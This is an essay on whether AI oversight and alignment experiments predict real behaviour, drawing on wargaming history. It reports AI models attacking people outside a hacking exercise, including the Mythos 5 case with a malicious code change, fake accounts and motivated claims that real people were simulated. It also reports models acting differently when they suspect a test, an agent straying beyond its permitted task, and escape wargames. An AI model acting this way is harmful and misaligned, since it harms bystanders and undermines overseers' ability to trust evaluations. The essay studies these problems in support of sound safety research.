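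More natural model organisms were not consistently harder to audit. Race-biased models with better medical accuracy revealed more about their bias, while gender-biased models that were better at chatting revealed less. Adding ordinary chat data, as Minder and colleagues had recommended, made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models learned to use bullet points from that data.

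Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these links are correlations and that a trainer could train for good scores without making a model more realistic. Using the original model as the standard is also a difficulty, because a long period of training that made a model misaligned would probably also change how it reasons and writes. An organism could therefore pass every test in the table and still differ from a model that became misaligned through such training.

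### The case for planted flaws

These problems are a reason to study naturally misaligned models instead, but researchers often don't know what is wrong with those models and have difficulty controlling for other causes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) makes this argument, which is the main defence of model organisms. When researchers plant a flaw themselves, they know what it is and can check their results against it.

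Their own study depended on such a key. They trained 108 organisms using seven methods that teach a model to agree with itself, for instance by giving the same answer to differently worded questions. Because they knew each organism's flaw, they could measure it before and after training. The training generally reduced reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) but increased sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. With a natural model, researchers might have noticed the greater consistency but missed that the model was now repeating wrong answers.

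Model organisms are also useful when a method fails on them. Sheshadri and colleagues think that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. If natural flaws are even harder to find, the tools would probably help little with those too, although a model might conceal a natural flaw less than these organisms were trained to conceal theirs. Success on an organism is weaker evidence than failure, because the tool may have picked up a trace of the training.

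### Knowing about the test and doubting the world

The model may also know it is in an experiment, a problem that even a perfect model organism would not solve. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. An outside evaluator has already declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

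Simulation awareness is a model's recognition that the people, websites or files around it are not real. It can occur separately from awareness of being tested. A model may know it is taking a hacking test while it has access to the real internet, or it may believe its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its morals.

The two kinds of awareness are likely to bias results in opposite directions. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well because it expects someone to check, like a player with a superior in the room, so the test makes it look safer than it is. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse than it would outside the test, like a player with no lives at stake.

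A simple formula shows how large the bias can be. If a model is aware in a share *a* of its runs, then

measured rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model causes harm in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it recognises an alignment test. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, the measured rate is 2.9%, about a seventh of the rate for an unsuspecting model. Suppose another model causes harm in 5% of runs when it thinks the people involved are real and in 40% when it thinks they are simulated. If it takes half of its runs for simulations, the measured rate is 22.5%, which is 4.5 times its rate when it thinks the people are real. If a model has both kinds of awareness, we have no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

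### The Mythos 5 investigation

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard the two are to separate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model went outside the exercise and attacked real people who had nothing to do with it. It submitted a malicious change to someone's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its notes, the model called the people "personas".

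Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the model had attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment without internet access or asked it about the maintainer.

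With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. If they are right, the model's claim that the world is simulated may sometimes be a justification for the attack rather than its cause.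 In those cases, correcting the mistaken belief would do little to prevent the attack.

The researchers next built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were, and ran each of eight models through them several times. In every exercise, the model had an authorised target but could also attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack on an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason it gave when it held back |
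|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
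| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

To measure awareness, the researchers had an AI model read the full written reasoning from each run. This reader recorded separately whether the model in the run had raised the possibility of a simulation and whether it had accepted this as a working assumption. The reader also recorded any suspicion that the exercise was an alignment test. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models from the runs what they thought the exercise was for.

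Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified alignment testing as the purpose 45% of the time when asked. The question may have given the model the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down. In the second case, counting written suspicions underestimates how often the model suspected a test.

The newer Anthropic models' low scores are therefore ambiguous. These models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is not clearly reassuring either, because the model mostly held back when an attack looked impractical.

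GPT-6 Astra's 32% has the opposite problem. It may overstate what the model would do on the real internet, because the model usually concluded, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left this result out of their main analysis of the July incident. In a separate report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI still calls the model's behaviour concerning and treats the effect of simulation awareness as an open question.

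Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding runs in which a model says its surroundings are fake, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people in July. They also cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. A model that excuses harm by calling the world a simulation could also do so outside a test.

All of this relies on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour. The exercises were also all about hacking, where a model has good reason to expect that some targets are simulated.

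### Whether realism changes behaviour

The simplest way to test for an effect of awareness is to tell the model about the test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) did this with questions about war. Adding one sentence that said the questions tested alignment made every model less hawkish, across 13 developer families. It changed the pattern of the judgements as well as their average level, so evaluators could not correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the score. This is good evidence that a blatant cue changes models' judgements, but most tests contain subtler cues, and a model's own suspicion could have a smaller effect.

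Evidence on how models behave when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. Two other models differed in the same direction. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a glaring hazard could both look like a test and prompt a refusal. In one episode, a model that suspected a test reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response, but decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it.

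Recognising a test can even encourage bad behaviour if the model thinks the test is about skill. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded it was in an artificial test of its capabilities and then tried routes outside the permitted task. The researchers do not think test awareness was the main cause of the behaviour. OpenAI's agents also recognised a well-known public test during the original incident, but this did not stop them. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

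Some researchers have tried to make models less aware that they are being tested by making tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had a simulator draft several versions of each event in a test. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts, and the simulator continued with the one most like real use. Combining this with a second technique made tests harder to distinguish from deployment than either did alone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that replaying real conversations also helps. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two features that can give a test away, the task and the environment, which includes replies from users and tools. The distinction is useful because better simulated replies will not disguise a task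 that nobody would set outside a test.

However, more convincing surroundings do not guarantee different behaviour. One way to check whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour is to change that awareness directly. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues (2025) altered a model's activations so that it acted less as if it were in a test, and its outputs moved towards those it gave in deployment. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of suspicious and unsuspicious runs. But the model was a model organism that the researchers had trained to behave differently under evaluation. The method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests without being trained to.

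## Checks that can be made before any real outcome is known

Defence researchers have four requirements for an experiment, which NATO's report on analytical wargaming also uses. A briefing by the US Army Test and Evaluation Command builds them around a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A is a new capability and B is its expected effect. In an oversight experiment, A might be that a layperson reads a debate before choosing an answer, and B that the layperson chooses correctly more often. The table restates the four requirements for oversight experiments.

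| Requirement | What can go wrong | What an oversight experiment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to use the new capability | It doesn't work, or the players ignore it | Judges who read the arguments and check them |
| Ability to detect a change in the effect | Random variation hides the change | Enough judges and questions to reveal a difference that matters |
| Ability to isolate the reason for the change | Other explanations fit equally well | A comparison that differs only in the method |
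| Ability to relate the results to actual operations | The effect depends on something peculiar to the experiment | Judges, AI systems and questions that share the deciding features of the target problem |

It is easy to overlook whether judges actually check solutions. In two of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges largely stopped checking after a critic had responded. The lack of benefit in those pairings is therefore mainly evidence about judges who don't check.

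The number of participants affects how small an improvement an experiment can reliably detect. The second study in *Confirmation bias* had 106 participants, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48, or about eight percentage points. It found no improvement, and people's scores varied so little that even a gain of three percentage points is unlikely. With only ten participants and the same averages and spread, a gain of five points would still have been plausible.

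Researchers may have to read the transcripts to isolate the cause of a result. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, people gave the right answer 72 times although the model had been wrong when asked beforehand. Only 40 of these were successes for supervision, in which the person caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by probing it. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In the remaining 12, the person made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful.

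A better comparison can also help identify the source of debate's benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a double consultancy condition, in which two AI experts write their arguments separately and the judge reads both. If debate beats double consultancy, the benefit comes from the exchange between the experts and not just from a second opinion.

Before any real outcome is known, researchers can only argue that an experiment's results relate to actual operations. Five further checks can strengthen or weaken that argument.

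### Methods known to be bad or good

A designer can test an experiment by including an oversight method that should score badly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe one called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer the AI picks. OpenTrust provides no oversight, but if the AI is usually right, an experiment that ranks methods by accuracy could put it first. The experiment's ranking of serious methods would then be suspect too, because it may reward them for deferring to the AI.

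Other measures do better. On the agent score difference, OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge believes a lie as fully as the truth. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which grades the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. OpenTrust never rejects an answer, so when 90% of the answers are right, it gets 0.95 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones, an average of 0.47.

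The designer should also test a method that ought to outperform the others. In the ice-cube experiment, some judges could receive a physicist's explanation of why the air bubble makes no difference. If these judges do no better than the others, something is wrong with the questions, the instructions or the judges, and we could learn nothing about debate from a poor result in the same experiment.

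Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an example from a neighbouring field. They audited activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations. To pass, a vector had to outperform three families of random vectors that disturbed the model's other output by the same amount. A vector against sycophancy failed in the Qwen model they audited. That failure could not be interpreted without knowing that the audit was possible to pass, so they also ran it on a vector for switching from English to French, which passed in both models they tried. But switching languages is a large and obvious change, so this result doesn't show that the audit would detect a subtle one.

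Wargamers have a similar rule. Downes-Martin and colleagues insist that Blue, the friendly side, must be able to lose, and that designers playtest a game by trying to break it. They would let sponsors play Red, the adversary, but never Blue or the umpire. In an oversight experiment, the equivalent would be for a method's inventors to play the dishonest debater against it.

### Changes to arbitrary rules

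Some of an experiment's rules have no counterpart in the target problem, such as the order in which two answers appear on the screen. A conclusion should still hold when the designer makes reasonable changes to these rules, which would show that they did not produce it. If it doesn't hold, either the conclusion is an artifact or the rule was less arbitrary than it seemed, and the designer has to find out which version of the rule is realistic.

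In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues varied the number of turns, gave judges worked examples and let them reason step by step, but these changes had little effect. Elasky and colleagues tried two prompts with one pair of models. Debate beat consultancy with both prompts, by 14.0 points with one and by 7.3 points with the other, which was simpler.

A rule that is harmless in one experiment may matter in another. Alternating turns made no significant difference in the mathematics debates run by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, but it significantly favoured the second speaker in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). That study used subjective questions, and speaking order may matter more when there is no correct answer to settle the debate.

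In League and Dawson's wargame, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own agendas and avoided war, even after one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. A designer could easily regard that instruction as an arbitrary detail, but it changed the outcome. Real governments do have aims, so anyone using the game to predict escalation has to decide which aims are realistic.

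Researchers can also choose their variations so that a result looks robust. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agree and report a consistent finding, which Vaccaro calls an illusion of robustness.

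Selective reporting can make a worthless oversight method look effective. Suppose that, with such a method, each model is equally likely to show a small gain or a small loss. If researchers choose three models in advance, all three will show gains 12.5% of the time. If they test six and report only three that showed gains, they will have three gains to report 66% of the time. To prevent this, Vaccaro proposes listing every variant beforehand and reporting all the results.

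### Several unlike games

If a method is good because of something that also matters in the target problem, it should do well in more than one kind of game. A designer can test this by running the same methods through several different kinds of game and comparing the rankings. If the rankings disagree, at most one can be correct for the target problem, and the designer should look for the feature of the games that changed the order. Agreement is encouraging, but how encouraging it is depends on the number of methods compared.

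Take five oversight methods, A to E, with invented ranks:

| Method | Rank in game 1 | Rank in game 2 | Difference, *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With *n* methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

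Five methods can be ranked in only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and 8 of these agree with game 1 at least as closely as game 2 does: the identical order, four that differ by a single swap of neighbours, and three that differ by two separate swaps, as game 2 does. A random ranking would therefore agree this well 6.7% of the time, which misses even the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The two games also disagree about which method is best, which is what a developer most wants to know.

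Most oversight studies compare fewer than five methods. With three methods, even identical rankings would arise by chance one time in six. With ten, a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. Adding games also makes chance agreement less likely. If a third game independently agreed with game 1 as closely as game 2 does, the probability of both agreements arising by chance would be (8/120)², or 1 in 225.

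That calculation only rules out luck. Two games can also agree because they share a flaw. Suppose the experimenters wrote the true answers with more care in both games, so the true answer is usually longer. A judge can then score well by picking the longer answer, and some methods make this easier than others. In the invented example below, each method's score is the number of points the judge gains over guessing, which is the sum of the points from the method's real help and the points from answer length.

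| Method | Real help | From length, game 1 | From length, game 2 | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 15 | 14 | 19 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The two games' rankings agree perfectly, with a correlation of 1, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But both games share the same bias. In the target problem, a dishonest AI could make its false answers as long as it liked, so only the real help would count, and the correct ranking is the exact reverse.

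Something similar happened in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, where debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions. If the two methods were equally good, debate would win all nine only once in 512 times. But all nine comparisons used the same rule, which made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. When the AI chose which answer to defend, judges did much better with debate than with consultancy if it chose the wrong answer, but slightly worse if it chose the right one.

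Before counting games, designers should list what the games share, such as the judge, the debating model, the two-answer format and the source of the answer key, because two games that differ in all of these are better evidence than nine that differ only in their questions.

### A growing capability gap

If an experiment faithfully imitates a capability gap, judges working alone should do worse as the gap widens, and a useful oversight method should slow that decline. If the results stay the same or vary erratically, the experiment may be measuring something else. Passing this check gives little evidence about gaps wider than those tested.

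In the wargame in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, stronger models did not escape more often than weaker ones. The researchers tried to change this by limiting each side to five actions a turn and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results barely changed. They suggest that the models may have used similar strategies, but the narrator could also be responsible. It was always the same Gemini model, and it reused material. A scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the games as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. If the narrator tells much the same story whatever the players attempt, a better plan will not make escape more likely. The designers could check by having people write an excellent escape plan and a hopeless one for the game's fictional company, and seeing whether the narrator treats them differently.

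It is hard to identify a trend from a few points, such as the five pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study. The gap here is the difference between the share of problems the debater can solve alone and the share the judge can solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gap | Debate's gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 or 7.3, depending on the prompt |
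| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |

Debate helped at the smallest gap, failed at the next two and helped again at the largest. The two largest gaps come from a different kind of problem, so the gap and the task change together. Elasky and colleagues found that they could separate the pairings where debate helped from those where it failed by measuring how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

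This is a sensible explanation, but any measure has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successful pairings highest by luck. Elasky and colleagues had also considered two other measures, which didn't work. If the three measures are independent, the chance that at least one would succeed by luck is 27%. They rightly treat their result as a hypothesis. They could test it by measuring the critic and judge in ten new pairings and predicting, before any debates, where debate will help.

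### Forecasts written down in advance

Writing down a forecast stops experimenters from deciding afterwards that they expected the result. A correct forecast supports the reasoning behind it, especially if other people expected something else. If the forecast is wrong, the experimenters don't understand their own experiment well enough to extrapolate from it to a harder problem.

*Confirmation bias* is the clearest case in oversight research. Before the first study, the researchers registered eight predictions. Four held, but these were mostly unsurprising, such as that people would move towards the model's answer. The predictions about whether the methods added anything failed. People with the model's help did worse than the model alone, though the researchers had expected them to do better, as they had in the earlier study by Bowman and colleagues. The result of one proxy experiment did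 not hold in another quite similar one, so anyone using a proxy to predict the target problem should be cautious.

The second study shows how a registered plan stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. After 67 people had finished, the researchers improved the instructions and changed the pay, and 39 more took part. In the first group, people who received a list of research questions scored significantly lower than those who didn't (72% against 74%). In the second group they scored 75% against 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without a plan, the researchers could have reported that the lists do harm, or blamed the first group's poor result on bad instructions. But they had registered an analysis of everyone together, so their main finding was that the lists made no significant difference.

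Vaccaro discusses several objections to preregistering AI experiments. Horton and colleagues argue that it has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because it lets researchers try hundreds of versions without telling readers. A more awkward objection is that researchers can run everything first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro would require them to disclose their pilot runs. They could still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement. Researchers may still explore if they label the work as exploratory, and they can register rules for changing course, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

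Oversight researchers use some of the five checks more than others. They often include a judge who works alone, vary a few rules and try judges of different strengths. They seem to rarely test deliberately worthless methods, register forecasts or rank several methods across different kinds of games. The rankings take a lot of work, but the other two take very little.

### Repeated games or single ones

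Most of these checks require running an experiment many times, and wargamers disagree about how much to repeat their games. Goldblum and Reddie argue for repeated, controlled games. To find out whether hypersonic weapons make war more likely, they would run several games with the weapons and several without, assign players at random and keep everything else the same. With colleagues, they built SIGNAL, a game in which each player's weapons are cards that researchers can add or remove. Its results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

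Their strongest point is that a wargame without a comparison cannot show what caused its outcome. If a game with hypersonic weapons ends in nuclear war, the same players might have started a nuclear war without those weapons. Playing a series of games doesn't help if the designers change several things between games, as they often do.

The best argument for the single exploratory game is that a controlled experiment varies only what its designers thought of. SIGNAL can compare weapons that have a card, but players can't invent new ones. In an open game, an experienced player can do something nobody planned for, and the umpires have to work out what would follow. Goldblum and Reddie accept that such games can help identify what information decision-makers need and which questions deserve study. They also admit that strict controls can make a game less realistic and leave players with fewer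 meaningful choices.

None of the three games in League and Dawson's original setup, a simulated border dispute, involved nuclear use. Earlier research by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. At that rate, three games in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 times, so even a few games are enough to show that the setups differ. They don't show why, because League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no assigned goals, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. To separate the effects of these two differences, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves.

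Open play followed by controlled repetition also suits oversight research. The OpenAI debates of 2019 were closer to exploratory games, because the team changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new trick. These debates uncovered the obfuscated argument problem, though they produced no reliable estimate of how often debate works. A thousand debates under the same rules, scored only for accuracy, could have shown that judges were often wrong without revealing why.

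## Comparing experiments with real outcomes

The checks so far compare experiments with each other. A harder test is to wait for the real event and compare it with what the experiment suggested. Oversight researchers have only recently begun to do this, but wargamers have been able to check their games against several real wars.

### The games before the Pacific war

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly fought a war with Japan in wargames. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, later told students there that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. People often quote this remark as evidence that wargames work. *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020) dates the speech to 1950. An essay from the Hoover Institution dates it to 1960 and calls the remark part of a myth about the games.

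Curry, who has edited and replayed many declassified games, compared the college's rules and scenarios from 1936 with the war itself:

| Rules and scenarios of 1936 | The war of 1941–45 |
|---|---|
| One decisive battle between the largest warships | Many smaller actions, with air power dominant |
| Gun battles mostly by day | Gun battles mostly by night, when the Japanese fought well |
| Central command of the whole fleet | Sudden torpedo hits that required local commanders to decide |
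| A minor role for aircraft | A major role for aircraft |
| No convoys | Important convoys |

The rules also left out Japan's Long Lance torpedo, which could reach about as far as a cruiser's guns. The US Navy did not learn the torpedo's range until 1943 and blamed submarines for the damage. More games would not have helped, because designers cannot include a weapon they have never heard of. Curry concedes that it is unfair to judge the games by their rules alone, since the rules have to cover battles that the designers think unlikely. But he finds that the scenarios were also wrong about what kind of war was coming.

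The games did better on larger questions. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, three decades of gaming produced a plan in which Japan attacked without warning and took the Philippines, and the United States then built up its forces, advanced from island to island and encircled Japan. The war mostly followed this plan, with a few major exceptions such as carrier task forces, unrestricted submarine warfare and the atomic bomb. Pyke (2016) found a similar split in American intelligence, which judged Japan's strategy and industry accurately but its tactics and technology poorly. Pyke argues that the strategic judgements mattered more, because the Americans planned a long war of attrition. The games therefore seem to have been faithful on the general course of the war, but not on how a battle would go.

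### The game before Midway

In early May 1942, a month before the battle of Midway, Japanese officers held a wargame of their plan to capture the island. According to Hanson's *Improving Operational Wargaming* (2016), the American side's carriers appeared earlier than expected, attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank and did serious damage. An umpire ruled the attack impossible and removed the American carriers as a threat. In the real battle, the US fleet attacked at essentially the same time and place, and Japan lost four carriers.

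This ruling was worse than the better-known decision to restore a sunken carrier, which Rubel defends. In the carrier case, the chief umpire reduced the bomb hits from nine to three, according to a book by two Japanese officers, Fuchida and Okumiya. Later historians accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting events, although Hanson notes that most of the disputed passages concern the battle, not the game.

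The Midway game's official result, an invasion that went smoothly, was badly wrong as a forecast, but the move that the umpire rejected was almost exactly right. Anyone judging the game afterwards can therefore pick whichever result supports their opinion of wargames. Registering a forecast in advance would have prevented this.

### Errors in declassified games

Some of the errors that Curry found can be detected without data from a real war, because the games contradict each other. In a British game, a Soviet T-62 tank had a 96% chance of hitting and destroying a stationary British tank at 750 metres with a single shot. In an American game from about the same time, the chance was 6% in a 30-second turn. At least one of these figures must be far off, and players would have learned very different tactics from the two games.

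Curry does not compare these figures with real combat, but he cites historical research on how well soldiers shoot. Soldiers do about ten times worse in realistic exercises than on a firing range, and about ten times worse again in battle. At those rates, a soldier who hits the target 90% of the time on the range would hit it about 1% of the time in battle. Performance can thus fall sharply between a clean test and the real situation even when the person and the skill are the same, and an exercise that looks realistic may show only the first of the two tenfold drops.

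It is often hard to tell whether a game was wrong. Curry calculates that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies within three days for lack of trucks. The games he could examine left this out. That may well be a serious error, but the invasion never happened, and most of the relevant games are still secret or lost. In 2020 he also called a 2003 board game's assumptions about scale completely wrong. The game had Russia sending 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO sending as many to oppose them, while the actual conflict when he wrote involved mostly small units. Two years later Russia invaded with roughly 150,000 troops, though NATO sent none.

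Curry concludes that professional games have more often than not given a flawed picture of future conflict, but are still valuable for practising decisions under pressure. His cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. He calls for studies of large numbers of old games to find out where designers usually go wrong.

### Remembered successes and games that change events

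Stories of successful games are even weaker evidence than stories of failures. In the 1930s, the writer Fletcher Pratt ran a naval game for hobbyists in New York. It suggested that three British cruisers could fight a German pocket battleship to a standstill, although professionals thought the cruisers might be lost. In 1939, three British cruisers did so at the Battle of the River Plate. People remember this result because it came true. To judge how accurate the game's predictions were, we would also need to know which ones turned out wrong.

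If people play enough games, some games will match later events by luck. Suppose each game has a 5% chance of closely resembling a later event. The chance that at least one of 100 games does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Nimitz himself said that people had played the war with Japan in many different ways. If the games between them covered nearly every possibility, that would explain why nothing surprised him, but he could not have learned from them which possibility to expect. Similarly, an AI company that runs hundreds of safety tests will be able to find one that seems to have predicted an incident after it happens.

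A game can also change the event it was meant to predict. In September 1941, the Japanese navy played through its planned attack on Pearl Harbor. In the game, American patrols disrupted both waves of aircraft, and Japan lost two carriers. As Hanson recounts, the planners then changed the route so that the carriers approached from the north and made the last stretch at high speed by night. The real attack succeeded, but counting the game as a failed forecast would be unfair, because it probably helped prevent the defeat it predicted.

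Games can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the Naval War College games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the US Navy's shift from battleships to carriers. The minor role of aircraft in the 1936 rules is some evidence against this, though a game with poor rules for aircraft can still give officers ideas. If Friedman is right, the war followed the American plan partly because the games had helped shape the fleet that carried it out.

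One cannot measure a forecast's accuracy by whether anyone acted on it, because even a correct warning may change nothing. For example, the Naval History and Heritage Command reports that American carriers "attacked" Pearl Harbor by surprise in at least four major fleet exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, though these were exercises with real ships and not wargames.

AI developers face the same complication. If a test shows that a new model misleads its reviewers, the developer will probably retrain the model or not release it. The problem then never appears in real use, and the test may look like a false alarm. To check the test fairly, the developer would have to forecast how often the retrained model will mislead people and compare the forecast with what happens after release. The developer cannot make this comparison for models it never releases, so the record covers only models that seemed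 safe enough to release.

### Forecasting by role-play

In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand, acted out how managers of rival companies would behave in a new market. The result differed so much from what they expected that they ignored it. One of them later said that the role-play had predicted what happened. This is another success recalled after the fact, but the researcher who recorded it later tested the method properly.

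*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts that few people would recognise and whose outcomes were already known. Each participant, usually a student, read a description of one role and adopted it, then read about the conflict. Participants formed groups with one person per role and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then chose the option on a list that best matched their decision. Other students read the same material and picked the option they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, received the material by email.

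Role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for students using their own judgement and 27% for guessing. Critics suggested that some other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. He also left out one of the original six, a conflict in which the opposing sides never met. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

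| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment by a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
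| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than game theory, its chance of beating the game theorists in all of them would be 1 in 256. The result was also unexpected. When Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be, the typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

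The design has several weaknesses. It covers only eight conflicts. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first contacted took part, and they were unpaid and may not have tried very hard, though those who spent more time or had more experience were no more accurate. The list of options also makes the task easier than real forecasting, because the list for a past conflict can be written to include the actual decision, while someone forecasting a future conflict may not think of the decision that people eventually make.

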